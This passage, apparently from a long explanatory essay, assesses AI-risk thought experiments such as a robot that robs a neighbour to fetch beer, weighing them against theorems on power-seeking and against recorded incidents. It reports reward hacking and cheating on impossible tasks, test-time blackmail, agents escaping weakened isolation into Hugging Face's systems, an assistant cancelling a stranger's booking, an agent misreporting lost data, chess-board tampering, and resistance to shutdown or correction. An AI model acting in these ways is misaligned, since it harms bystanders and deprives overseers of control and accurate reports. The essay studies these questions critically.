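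His other support is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "rewarded" people for having children, but it produced people who pursue status and pleasure and who invented contraception. The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that aim at another. Developers may still do better, since they can inspect a model's behaviour, change the training and try again, whereas natural selection had no plan to follow.

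Plenty of evidence shows that models learn to game their grading. For example, many models "passed" programming tasks that were impossible. Karnofsky's step from this behavior to a takeover is a forecast, and it depends on the remaining premises.

Karnofsky also distinguishes between a system that aims for the wrong state of the world and one that only does incidental or accidental damage, and he thinks the first is much more dangerous. The beer robot falls somewhere between the two. It uses force deliberately, but its owner shares its aim of getting him a beer. Once the beer arrives, the robot has no further use for violence. By contrast, a robot that had learned to aim for high ratings would have a reason to keep the neighbour from complaining, to control what its owner found out, and to protect next month's ratings as well as tonight's.

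The second premise is therefore more believable, and more worrying, when the system's goals are badly trained rather than badly worded. The beer story is then a less suitable illustration, because the frightening system behaves well whenever anybody is looking. Karnofsky's conclusion is about what happens by default, but developers do take precautions, and some of these have worked on the tests designed for them. His argument is therefore better as a reason for taking precautions than as a prediction that they will fail.

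### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove, for agents in general, that seeking power pays. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that their theorems fall well short of what the catastrophe argument needs. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money and power, would help with a wide range of goals.
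- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, and he hopes his employer will keep paying him. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So we can't tell how far an agent will go to get something just from knowing that it would be useful.

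One of the theorems resembles the beer calculation. In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled an agent that can move resources between separate regions of a universe. If the agent is indifferent to a region and could do better elsewhere by stripping that region of resources, every optimal strategy takes something from it. If the agent does care about the region, but nothing there can change its utility by more than c, it will still strip the region whenever doing so gains it more than c elsewhere.

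The neighbour's kitchen is such a region. The gain from robbing it is 0.03, and c corresponds to λ, the penalty the robot assigns to an injury. Thorstad accepts the result and finds it unsurprising, comparing it to his own lack of concern for the welfare of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The theorem does not specify how much weight the agent gives to the region where people live. If the designers made that weight large enough, the same mathematics implies that the agent would bring in resources from everywhere else for humanity's benefit.

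A later theorem, by Alex Turner and others in 2021, uses a counting argument. Suppose that an agent can switch itself off or settle in any one of nine other states, and that the rewards are shuffled at random among the ten. Being off will be the best state in only one shuffle out of ten, so a patient agent will usually avoid it. The theorem itself is more general and precise, but the basic idea is that an agent is more likely to find a good option if it keeps more of them open, and switching off leaves it with none.

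Thorstad responds with an analogy in which he could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the true moral values of these four acts would count against helping. This is no reason to expect him to harm her, because nobody has shuffled his values. Designers don't choose rewards at random either. They may choose them badly, but we can't learn how badly from a theorem about most possible rewards.

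He also shows how easily the counting argument can be reversed. Suppose the designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland now offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If a sophisticated agent would treat the sheep-counting states as one because they are so alike, then counting states was always a poor guide to its behaviour. If it would instead go to Dreamland, the designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

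A defender of the errand argument can reply that it doesn't depend on what most agents would do. Thorstad spares the bank and the old lady because he cares about people, which the beer robot doesn't. Once the storyteller has left the neighbour out of the robot's objective, the comparison of 0.98 with 0.95 is enough to decide what the robot does. This reply works well for the neighbour, and it makes much of Thorstad's criticism a matter of whether objectives will omit people so completely.

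Thorstad's point about degree is harder to answer. A robot can have a reason to take one bottle without having a reason to seize the brewery, let alone the government, and in the earlier calculations even a small risk of arrest was enough to make it buy the beer instead. Thorstad also suggests simple repairs that the theorems don't rule out. For example, an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act for which that probability is too low. If the estimates were good, this might do a lot to prevent catastrophes, but it wouldn't protect the neighbour, since stealing a beer isn't catastrophic.

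### How much care the machine would need

A machine with a reason to do enormous harm might still pose little danger if ordinary precautions could stop it. *What does it mean for AI to be "safe"?*, a short essay by Crawford from June 2023, offers a scale for comparing how much caution technologies require. At level 1, where Crawford puts the most dangerous pathogens, no one can use the technology safely. At level 2, where he puts airliners and power plants, it is safe only if people use it very carefully. At level 3, where he puts cars, it is safe unless people are reckless or malicious. At level 4, nobody can do serious harm with it.

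A week later, Crawford applied the scale to Russell's coffee robot. If merely sending an AI for coffee risks it taking over the world, then AI belongs at level 1, with the pathogens. Crawford puts AI between levels 2 and 3. He agrees that a dead robot can't fetch coffee, but sees no reason why every plan should include the robot protecting itself. In his view, a harmless goal becomes dangerous only under extreme pressure to optimise.

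His example of such pressure comes from Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, which describes a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. Any plan that succeeds with probability 0.999… can be made slightly more likely to succeed by using up one more star. Crawford replies that this would be a terrible return on investment. Companies want machines that understand costs, and even a real paperclip factory would aim for a profit and avoid flooding the market. He mentions one counter-argument, that a moderate machine might hand the job to an immoderate one, as the sorcerer's apprentice did with the broom, but dismisses it as speculation on top of speculation.

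The economic argument is persuasive about stars but less so about smaller excesses. The neighbour bears the cost of a stolen beer, so a machine that weighs only its owner's costs will count the theft as a saving. Companies also have good commercial reasons to build agents that don't give up easily.

In his 2023 review of the evidence, which is now dated, Crawford found many cases of reward hacking but hardly any of power-seeking. Testers had judged GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. In a simulated hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to lock away the ramps, but only after the seekers had learned to use them to climb over walls. Since that review, models have resorted to blackmail in tests and have broken into real companies' systems. Most did so to finish a task or in a fictional scenario that researchers had designed to elicit such behavior,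 so these cases still look more like ruthless pursuit of a task than a general tendency to seek power.

The scale has held up better. The professionals who ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in had deliberately weakened the models' refusals, relied on isolation that failed, and were slow to notice. This looks like a level 2 technology in the hands of people who were not careful enough. It is hard to reconcile with level 3 unless we call OpenAI reckless. It doesn't put AI at level 1 either, because better isolation would probably have kept the agents in. But the scale describes a technology at one time, and people who fear a catastrophe are talking about more capable systems.

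Whether people would have time to learn better precautions depends partly on how fast those systems arrive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will suddenly become much more capable. It argues that a general-purpose technology has its effects when people turn better methods into applications, not when the methods themselves improve. On that view, robots would do many smaller harms, such as robbing neighbours, before any robot could threaten a country, and their makers would have the chance to respond. The essay aims to state a worldview rather than prove it, and it is more reassuring about the work companies choose to give AI than about an agent that escapes during a test.

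### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how exactly humanity would survive AI over the next few thousand years, whereas sceptics usually ask how exactly AI would destroy it. They count three outcomes as destruction: extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They find four main ways to avoid destruction, and a difficulty with each.

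In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A plateau is less likely if AI can help to improve AI. AI also wouldn't have to become superintelligent to be dangerous, since millions of systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons.

In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. But every country and company gains by carrying on while the others stop.

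*Alignment* means that powerful systems have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. They don't have to be benevolent, and indifference to people would be enough. However, indifferent systems would compete with people for resources, and developers have little use for them. If a group of these systems left peacefully for space, developers would go back to building ones that stayed.

With *oversight*, people can reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off, but this has to keep working. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, the total risk would be about 1% over a decade and about 95% over three thousand years.

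Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply together the chances that each safeguard fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this calculation for several hypothetical people with different opinions. The upper rows of the table show the chance that each safeguard works.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
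|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident about the ways of surviving it. The table does show that moderate hopes do not make the risk negligible. But its estimates range from one in ten thousand to about two in three, and the method gives no way to choose between the columns.

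Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, attacks the case against alignment in particular. He points out that nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That inference would also need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the sort of people who control them. He makes the same complaint about power as Thorstad. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. To support their conclusion about catastrophe, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best course is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. Svarc finds no defence of this claim in their paper.

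In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which works only between powers that can hurt each other. People might have no way to deter machines far stronger than themselves. They add that an AI would have more reason to seek power in a hostile world, where people kept deleting it, replacing it and taking the proceeds of its work. But they say they never meant to prove that alignment would fail. For their purposes, it is enough if the argument about power "shaves a few percentage points" off the chances of alignment succeeding. This position is reasonable but much weaker than people who know the coffee robot example might expect, since the robot's reason to disable its off switch was supposed to be close to a mathematical certainty.

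Dung, who also commented on the paper, objected that its four ways of surviving may not be the only ones. For instance, there might be many powerful AIs, with the well-behaved ones restraining the others, much as LeCun hoped guard machines would. If the list is incomplete, the method gives only an upper limit on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that it makes much difference, because they think their list covers most of the likely ways to survive.

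Another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, distinguishes disasters that strike all at once, such as a nuclear war, from those that build up slowly, such as a financial crisis. The slow kind fits the beer story better than a robot coup does. Millions of robots on separate errands could each take slightly more than people would have allowed, without any of them planning to dominate anyone or having larger goals than the story gives them. Nothing in the story makes this outcome likely, however.

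Small disasters might even help by leading to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to one, as the Hindenburg fire was for airships. To lead to a ban, an accident must clearly be the AI's fault, and people must not think they could have avoided it by adjusting the machine. The beer robot's attack would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the manufacturer would announce that it had raised the penalty for injuries and would be selling the robots again within months.

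### Starting from machines that exist

In his 2023 paper, Dung gives a different argument, which doesn't need a story about an errand. He begins with two real systems that behaved in ways their designers did not want. ChatGPT made confident false statements, and in one exchange insisted that 47 is larger than 64. An agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the race. It went in circles, crashing into a wall and another boat, because it could score more points by hitting the same targets repeatedly than by racing.

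Systems also do unwanted things because they are incompetent, so Dung gives three reasons to think that these two had the wrong goals. The behaviour people wanted was no harder than what the systems did. Less capable systems sometimes do better, since a clumsier agent might never have found the loop and would just have raced. And slight changes to a question could improve a language model's answers, which suggests that it already had the necessary ability. The boat is the more convincing case, because a chatbot that gets 47 and 64 the wrong way round may just be bad at arithmetic.

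Dung draws five general lessons from such cases about misalignment, by which he means a mismatch between a system's goals and the goals its designers intended. Misalignment can be hard to predict and detect, and it can be hard to fix. It doesn't depend on one method of training, and it tends to make a system less useful. Some degree of misalignment is the normal result of machine learning unless developers work to prevent it.

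He then asks what would happen with much more capable systems. There are grounds for hope, because people have less reason to deploy a machine that doesn't do what they want, and a more capable machine may learn more accurately from feedback. But it will also be better at finding loopholes, and its work will be harder for people to check. If it understands that it is in training, it may behave well until nobody can correct it.

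This route is much stronger than the beer story on the first two premises, because it gives evidence for what the story only assumes. Its advantage is smaller later in the argument. To explain why a misaligned system would resist correction, Dung relies on the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself, which is the same reasoning as in the coffee robot example. Thorstad's question about how far an agent would go therefore applies here too.

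One merit of Dung's route is that people can check its predictions as new models appear. So far the results are mixed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training models to reason made them cheat more, as Dung would expect. But Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than Claude Opus 4.6 on the same impossible tasks, even though it is the more capable model.

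## How much an invented case can prove

New models can prove Dung's predictions wrong, but no event can change how the beer story ends, because a storyteller decided that the robot would rob the neighbour. A thought experiment can refute a general claim, show how something would come about, or suggest how likely it is, and people easily confuse these uses. The beer story can still refute a general claim on its own. It explains how the harm comes about only if the storyteller adds a model of how the robot chooses, and it doesn't indicate how likely the harm is.

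### One counterexample

The story refutes the claim that a harmless goal guarantees harmless behaviour, because a single possible exception, however unlikely, is enough to refute a guarantee. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls this type of thought experiment a "necessity refuter", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996). The best-known examples are Edmund Gettier's cases against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In a similar case, someone glances at a stopped clock at the one minute when it happens to be right. That person has a justified true belief about the time but doesn't know the time, so the definition is wrong even if such cases are rare.

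A refutation of this kind can still fail if its author has overlooked a possibility. The Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite because, if it had an edge, a spear thrown at the edge would either fly on or be stopped by something beyond it. He had not considered that space might be finite and have no edge, as a circle has a finite length but no end. The beer story would fail in a similar way if no mind could be clever enough to plan a robbery and still be indifferent to the victim. But the expected-utility formula describes such a mind without contradiction, so the refutation stands.

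However, the invented case refutes only the weak claim that a harmless goal makes harm impossible, which LeCun and Pinker never made. They said that competent people would add safeguards, and an imaginary robot without safeguards cannot refute that.

### The argument inside the story

Norton argues in *On Thought Experiments* (2004) that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. They perform "no epistemic magic", as he wrote in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002). Whatever they teach us about the world comes from their premises, including unstated ones.

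One of Norton's examples seems to disprove Einstein's special relativity, which holds that moving objects shrink in their direction of travel. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same length, and sends the rod gliding towards the slot at an angle. Seen from the plate, the moving rod has shrunk and slips through, but seen from the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so the rod cannot fit. Norton finds the mistake by writing the story out as a numbered argument. One premise is that the rod and the slot stay parallel from both points of view. According to relativity they don't, and when the tilt is taken into account, the rod passes through from either point of view.

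The beer story can be written out in the same way:

1. The robot's objective is for its owner to have a beer as soon and as surely as possible.
2. This objective gives no weight to the neighbour.
3. The robot carries out whichever available plan best serves its objective.
4. Robbing the neighbour is an available plan, and it serves the objective best.
5. Therefore, the robot robs the neighbour.

The conclusion follows, but most storytellers mention only the order and the robbery and leave the audience to supply the rest. The third premise is the model of how the robot chooses. Without it, the robot might take any plan that was good enough, and the story could end in different ways. The comparison of 0.98 with 0.95 therefore explains the robbery, and the neighbour and the bottle only make the comparison easier to remember.

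Daniel Dennett, who coined the term "intuition pump", would not call such a story an argument. In 1980 he applied the term to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. In Brockman's *Chapter 10 "INTUITION PUMPS"* (1996), Dennett recalls that he first meant the term as a criticism. He explains that such stories have no conclusion but get people to say "Aha!" He also thinks they are fine if people use them correctly, and counts Plato's cave among them.

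In the filmed lesson *Daniel Dennett*, Dennett teaches a test he learned from Douglas Hofstadter, which is to "twiddle all the knobs". The listener changes one detail of the story at a time and sees whether the intuition remains. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes the two men's reason, which is that a story may leave out complications because they don't matter, or it may persuade people only because it leaves them out.

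The beer story seems at first to prove little, because whether the robot attacks the neighbour depends on details as trivial as the queue at the shop. The robot would buy the beer instead if the shop had a second till, or if attacking carried a small risk of being seized and missing later errands. Most listeners nevertheless conclude that a robot with this objective would attack.

We can also change what the robot has to fetch. Suppose its owner is diabetic and needs insulin within ten minutes, and the neighbour has a spare dose but won't give it up. Many people would want the robot to take it. Listeners recoil from the original robbery partly because a beer is worth so little, but the robot compares 0.98 with 0.95 in both cases. Its willingness to use force is therefore a smaller fault than its willingness to use the same force for a beer as for a life.

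Under all these changes, the neighbour's safety plays no part in the robot's decision as long as the objective and the rule for choosing stay the same. This is true even on the evenings when the robot goes to the shop. The story illustrates that point well, but it is much less reliable as a forecast of violence.

### Why the story gives no odds

A forecast would need to include how often the premises are true, but a storyteller can simply make them true. The storyteller chooses the robot's objective, the contents of the fridge and the plan that works best. The beer robot's makers apparently never tested it with an empty fridge or limited the strength of its grip, and it doesn't call its owner to ask what to do. One robot without these safeguards is enough to refute a guarantee, so a story written for that purpose can leave them out. But estimating how likely a robbery is requires knowing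 how often robots would lack them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar complaint by the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who distrusted stories about people splitting in two like amoebas because they leave out too much of the background. It answers that a thought experiment improves as its author fills in the relevant details. Adding details helps explain how something would happen, but it is risky when judging how likely it is, because a new detail can make a story more convincing without making it more probable.

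Psychologists call the resulting mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, as the neighbour's full fridge supplies a reason for the robbery. If the beer story depends on six details, each with a 70% chance of being true given the ones before, the whole story has about a 12% chance of being true.

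Yudkowsky (2007) explains in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that storytellers can't correct for this because they have to choose one specific future and can't write "I don't know". He parodies a story that states its uncertainty, in which the weapon a hero carries onto an alien ship has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword, a 20% chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of being a black disc.

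Yudkowsky mainly complains that people treat fiction as data. When he mentioned advanced AI, someone would object that it led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if reporting a real event. Nobody believed the film, but it came to mind as readily as a real case would have. Yudkowsky also thinks that a vivid story makes people skip most of the work of narrowing down the possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves their number, so it takes 100 bits to single out one future among 2¹⁰⁰. Someone with 98 bits has already narrowed them down to four. A person who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked out one possibility without any of that evidence. By the same arithmetic, a beer story with twenty yes-or-no details is one of about a million possible stories.

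Yudkowsky's warning about people who cite films applies equally to anyone who cites the beer robot, or his own smiley machine, as a case of AI going wrong.

### The drone that attacked its operator

At the start of June 2023, newspapers and social media users mistook a story of this kind for an experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had told it in May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the story, according to PolitiFact, a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final instruction. Its training had reinforced destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, it attacked the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

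The Society's report of the conference presented this as a simulated test, and the story spread widely. On 2 June the Society added a correction, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes. Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that nobody would need to run it to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation.

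The correction didn't change the plot, but it removed nearly all of the story's value as evidence. In the thought experiment, whoever invented the drone also invented its attack on the operator. If someone had instead trained such a drone in a simulator, the attack would have been a result, and it could have surprised the trainers.

Hamilton has a point about the mechanism. A drone that scored only for destroyed missile sites, knew about its operator and could fire at will would gain by removing the operator, for the same reason that Russell's coffee robot gains by disabling its off switch. But the argument needs all three conditions, and the last fits the story badly. If the operator had to approve every shot, the drone could not have fired at the operator without permission. The story works only if the drone could fire after the operator said no, and an air force that had given the matter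 even a little thought would presumably have made that impossible.

### Silly examples

People who doubted that superintelligence was a serious risk kept asking the blogger Jeff Kaufman for an example. In *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), he wrote that no example he had seen made him think "yes, I see how that could happen", and that they all seemed "kind of silly". His list starts with Bostrom's paperclips and a machine that turns everything into hardware for calculating pi. In another, a program meant to reduce the incidence of cancer designs an effective preventive drug. The drug contains a molecular clock, and years later it kills everyone who has taken it, because dead people don't get cancer. The longest example is about Turry, a machine that practises writing "We love our customers" on cards, exterminates humanity and covers the earth with mile-high stacks of paper.

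Kaufman thought that such stories did real damage. Each one invites the reply "but why wouldn't you just...", and critics who have an easy reply stop listening. He noted that other threats to humanity don't have this problem, because it is easy to describe what could happen. Norton would probably say that these stories depend on undefended premises. The cancer story, for example, works only if the program can plan decades ahead and nobody who tests the drug notices the clock.

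The usual defence is that the examples are only illustrations. Kaufman himself was fairly sure that Bostrom had not meant the paperclips to be realistic, and 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the cancer story, introduced it as "highly simplified". Few people object to illustrations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Karl Popper accepted thought experiments that explain or criticise a theory and was suspicious only of those used to support one.

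This is a fair defence, but it also limits how writers can use the story. If Turry only illustrates a theory, whether a reader laughs or shudders at her is not evidence for or against the theory. Writers can't dismiss the laughter by calling the story an illustration and then count the shudder as evidence.

The beer story is less vulnerable to Kaufman's complaint than most of the cases on his list, because it involves no nanotechnology and harms only one person. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes Dennett's rule of thumb that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. By that rule the beer story has become more useful over time, because when Russell's coffee robot first appeared in print, no machine could have understood the errand, let alone found a forbidden way to finish it.

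### The story beside the record

The closest real case so far may be one that CSIRO reports from Australia. Someone using a personal AI assistant to book gym classes asked it to move them up a waiting list. The assistant cancelled another person's reservation, which nobody had told it to do. This is almost the same as the beer errand, except that the user wanted a place in a class rather than a bottle, and nobody's arm was broken.

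The table compares the story's main features with what agents did in 2025 and 2026.

| In the beer story | In the record |
|---|---|
| The honest way is slow or unsure, so the robot uses a forbidden one | Common in tests, and the pattern of the Hugging Face break-in |
| A stranger to the errand has what the robot needs | Hugging Face, the programmer who rejected an agent's code, and the gym-goer |
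| The robot knows its owner would object | Often true, but some models talked themselves into thinking that a real target was simulated or permitted |
| The owner gets a real beer | Rare in the tests, where agents more often handed over the equivalent of an empty bottle |
| The victim suffers a physical injury | The harm was to data, computer systems and one man's reputation, while the robot that fetched butter mostly got lost |
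| The robot always acts on one fixed objective | The same model behaved differently from run to run, and some cheated far less when they were allowed to give up |
| The robot works alone | At Hugging Face, agents discussed their tasks with one another |

The story was right on its main point, that an agent may understand an order and still harm someone else in completing it. It was wrong about bodies and strength, and its robot was far more single-minded than real agents are.

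It also leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. The beer robot has no manufacturer, so nobody switches off its safeguards for a test, sets up the isolation wrongly or takes a week to notice what it has done. The robot never tells its owner anything false, unlike Replit's agent, which wrongly told a user that his data could not be recovered. No storyteller seems to have imagined the opposite fault, in which an agent secretly sabotages its task because it disapproves.

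The story deserves some credit for its successes. Wiener and Russell described the general pattern before any machine could show it, and the rival expectation, that a machine able to understand an order would also respect its limits, has failed several times. The credit should be limited, though, because people have told so many stories about uncooperative machines that some were bound to resemble something that happened. The successes also don't show how often agents behave this way, because people record the errands that go wrong and forget the ones that go well.

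### Chimpanzees and chess

Real incidents can mislead too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The researchers noted such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs.

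Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same habits in AI research. One often-repeated anecdote is that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out machines, and lied to the worker about being blind. People seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to use the website for the model because it couldn't. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games in the chess tests, but they point out that the testers' definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones.

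Summerfield and colleagues also object to contrived scenarios. In the blackmail test, the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that a model's wavering between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be less alarming than it sounds, because the model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. They add that playing a gangster convincingly does not show that an actor has a taste for crime.

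A test scenario of this kind is a thought experiment run on a model. Like the storyteller, the researcher chooses the temptation and removes the alternatives, but unlike the storyteller, the researcher doesn't decide how the scenario ends. In the later version of the blackmail test, some models never took the harmful action.

Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and in what circumstances, and to compare it with a control. Some later work does this. The email test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, for example, included a control message about a different assistant. The Hugging Face break-in had a real victim, so it can't be dismissed as play-acting, but it is still a single incident under unusual conditions.

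### When the models read the stories

Language models learn from text that includes many stories about AI doing harm, so the stories might help produce the behaviour they describe. That would weaken the comparison above, because a model blackmailing an engineer as machines do in fiction would not be independent evidence that the fiction was right.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on different texts. They trained one model on ordinary web text, another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, and two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well. The researchers then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI, and gave it two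 possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as making a successor loyal to itself instead of to its developers. Some of the situations came from the added documents, and others were ones the documents had not been written to match.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
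| Stories and reports of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and reports of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in the models' training clearly affected their answers, but the documents about bad AI had surprisingly little effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After all four models went through the same further training as assistants, the one trained on documents about bad AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help later training remove it.

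The filtered model's better score doesn't show that robot stories in particular were to blame, because the filter also removed news, research and everything else about AI. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones and only chose between two answers, so nobody knows whether the effect would apply to an agent with a task to finish. Stories also can't easily explain why training models to reason made them cheat more on programming tests.

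These results give little reason to stop telling the beer story. For each matching question, the models were trained on nearly 2,800 documents about AI making the wrong choice, but their answers changed only slightly. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which lasted through the later training. In many of them, the AI considers the harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and does something else. In a beer story like that, the robot would notice the neighbour's bottle, think about taking it, and walk to the shop instead.
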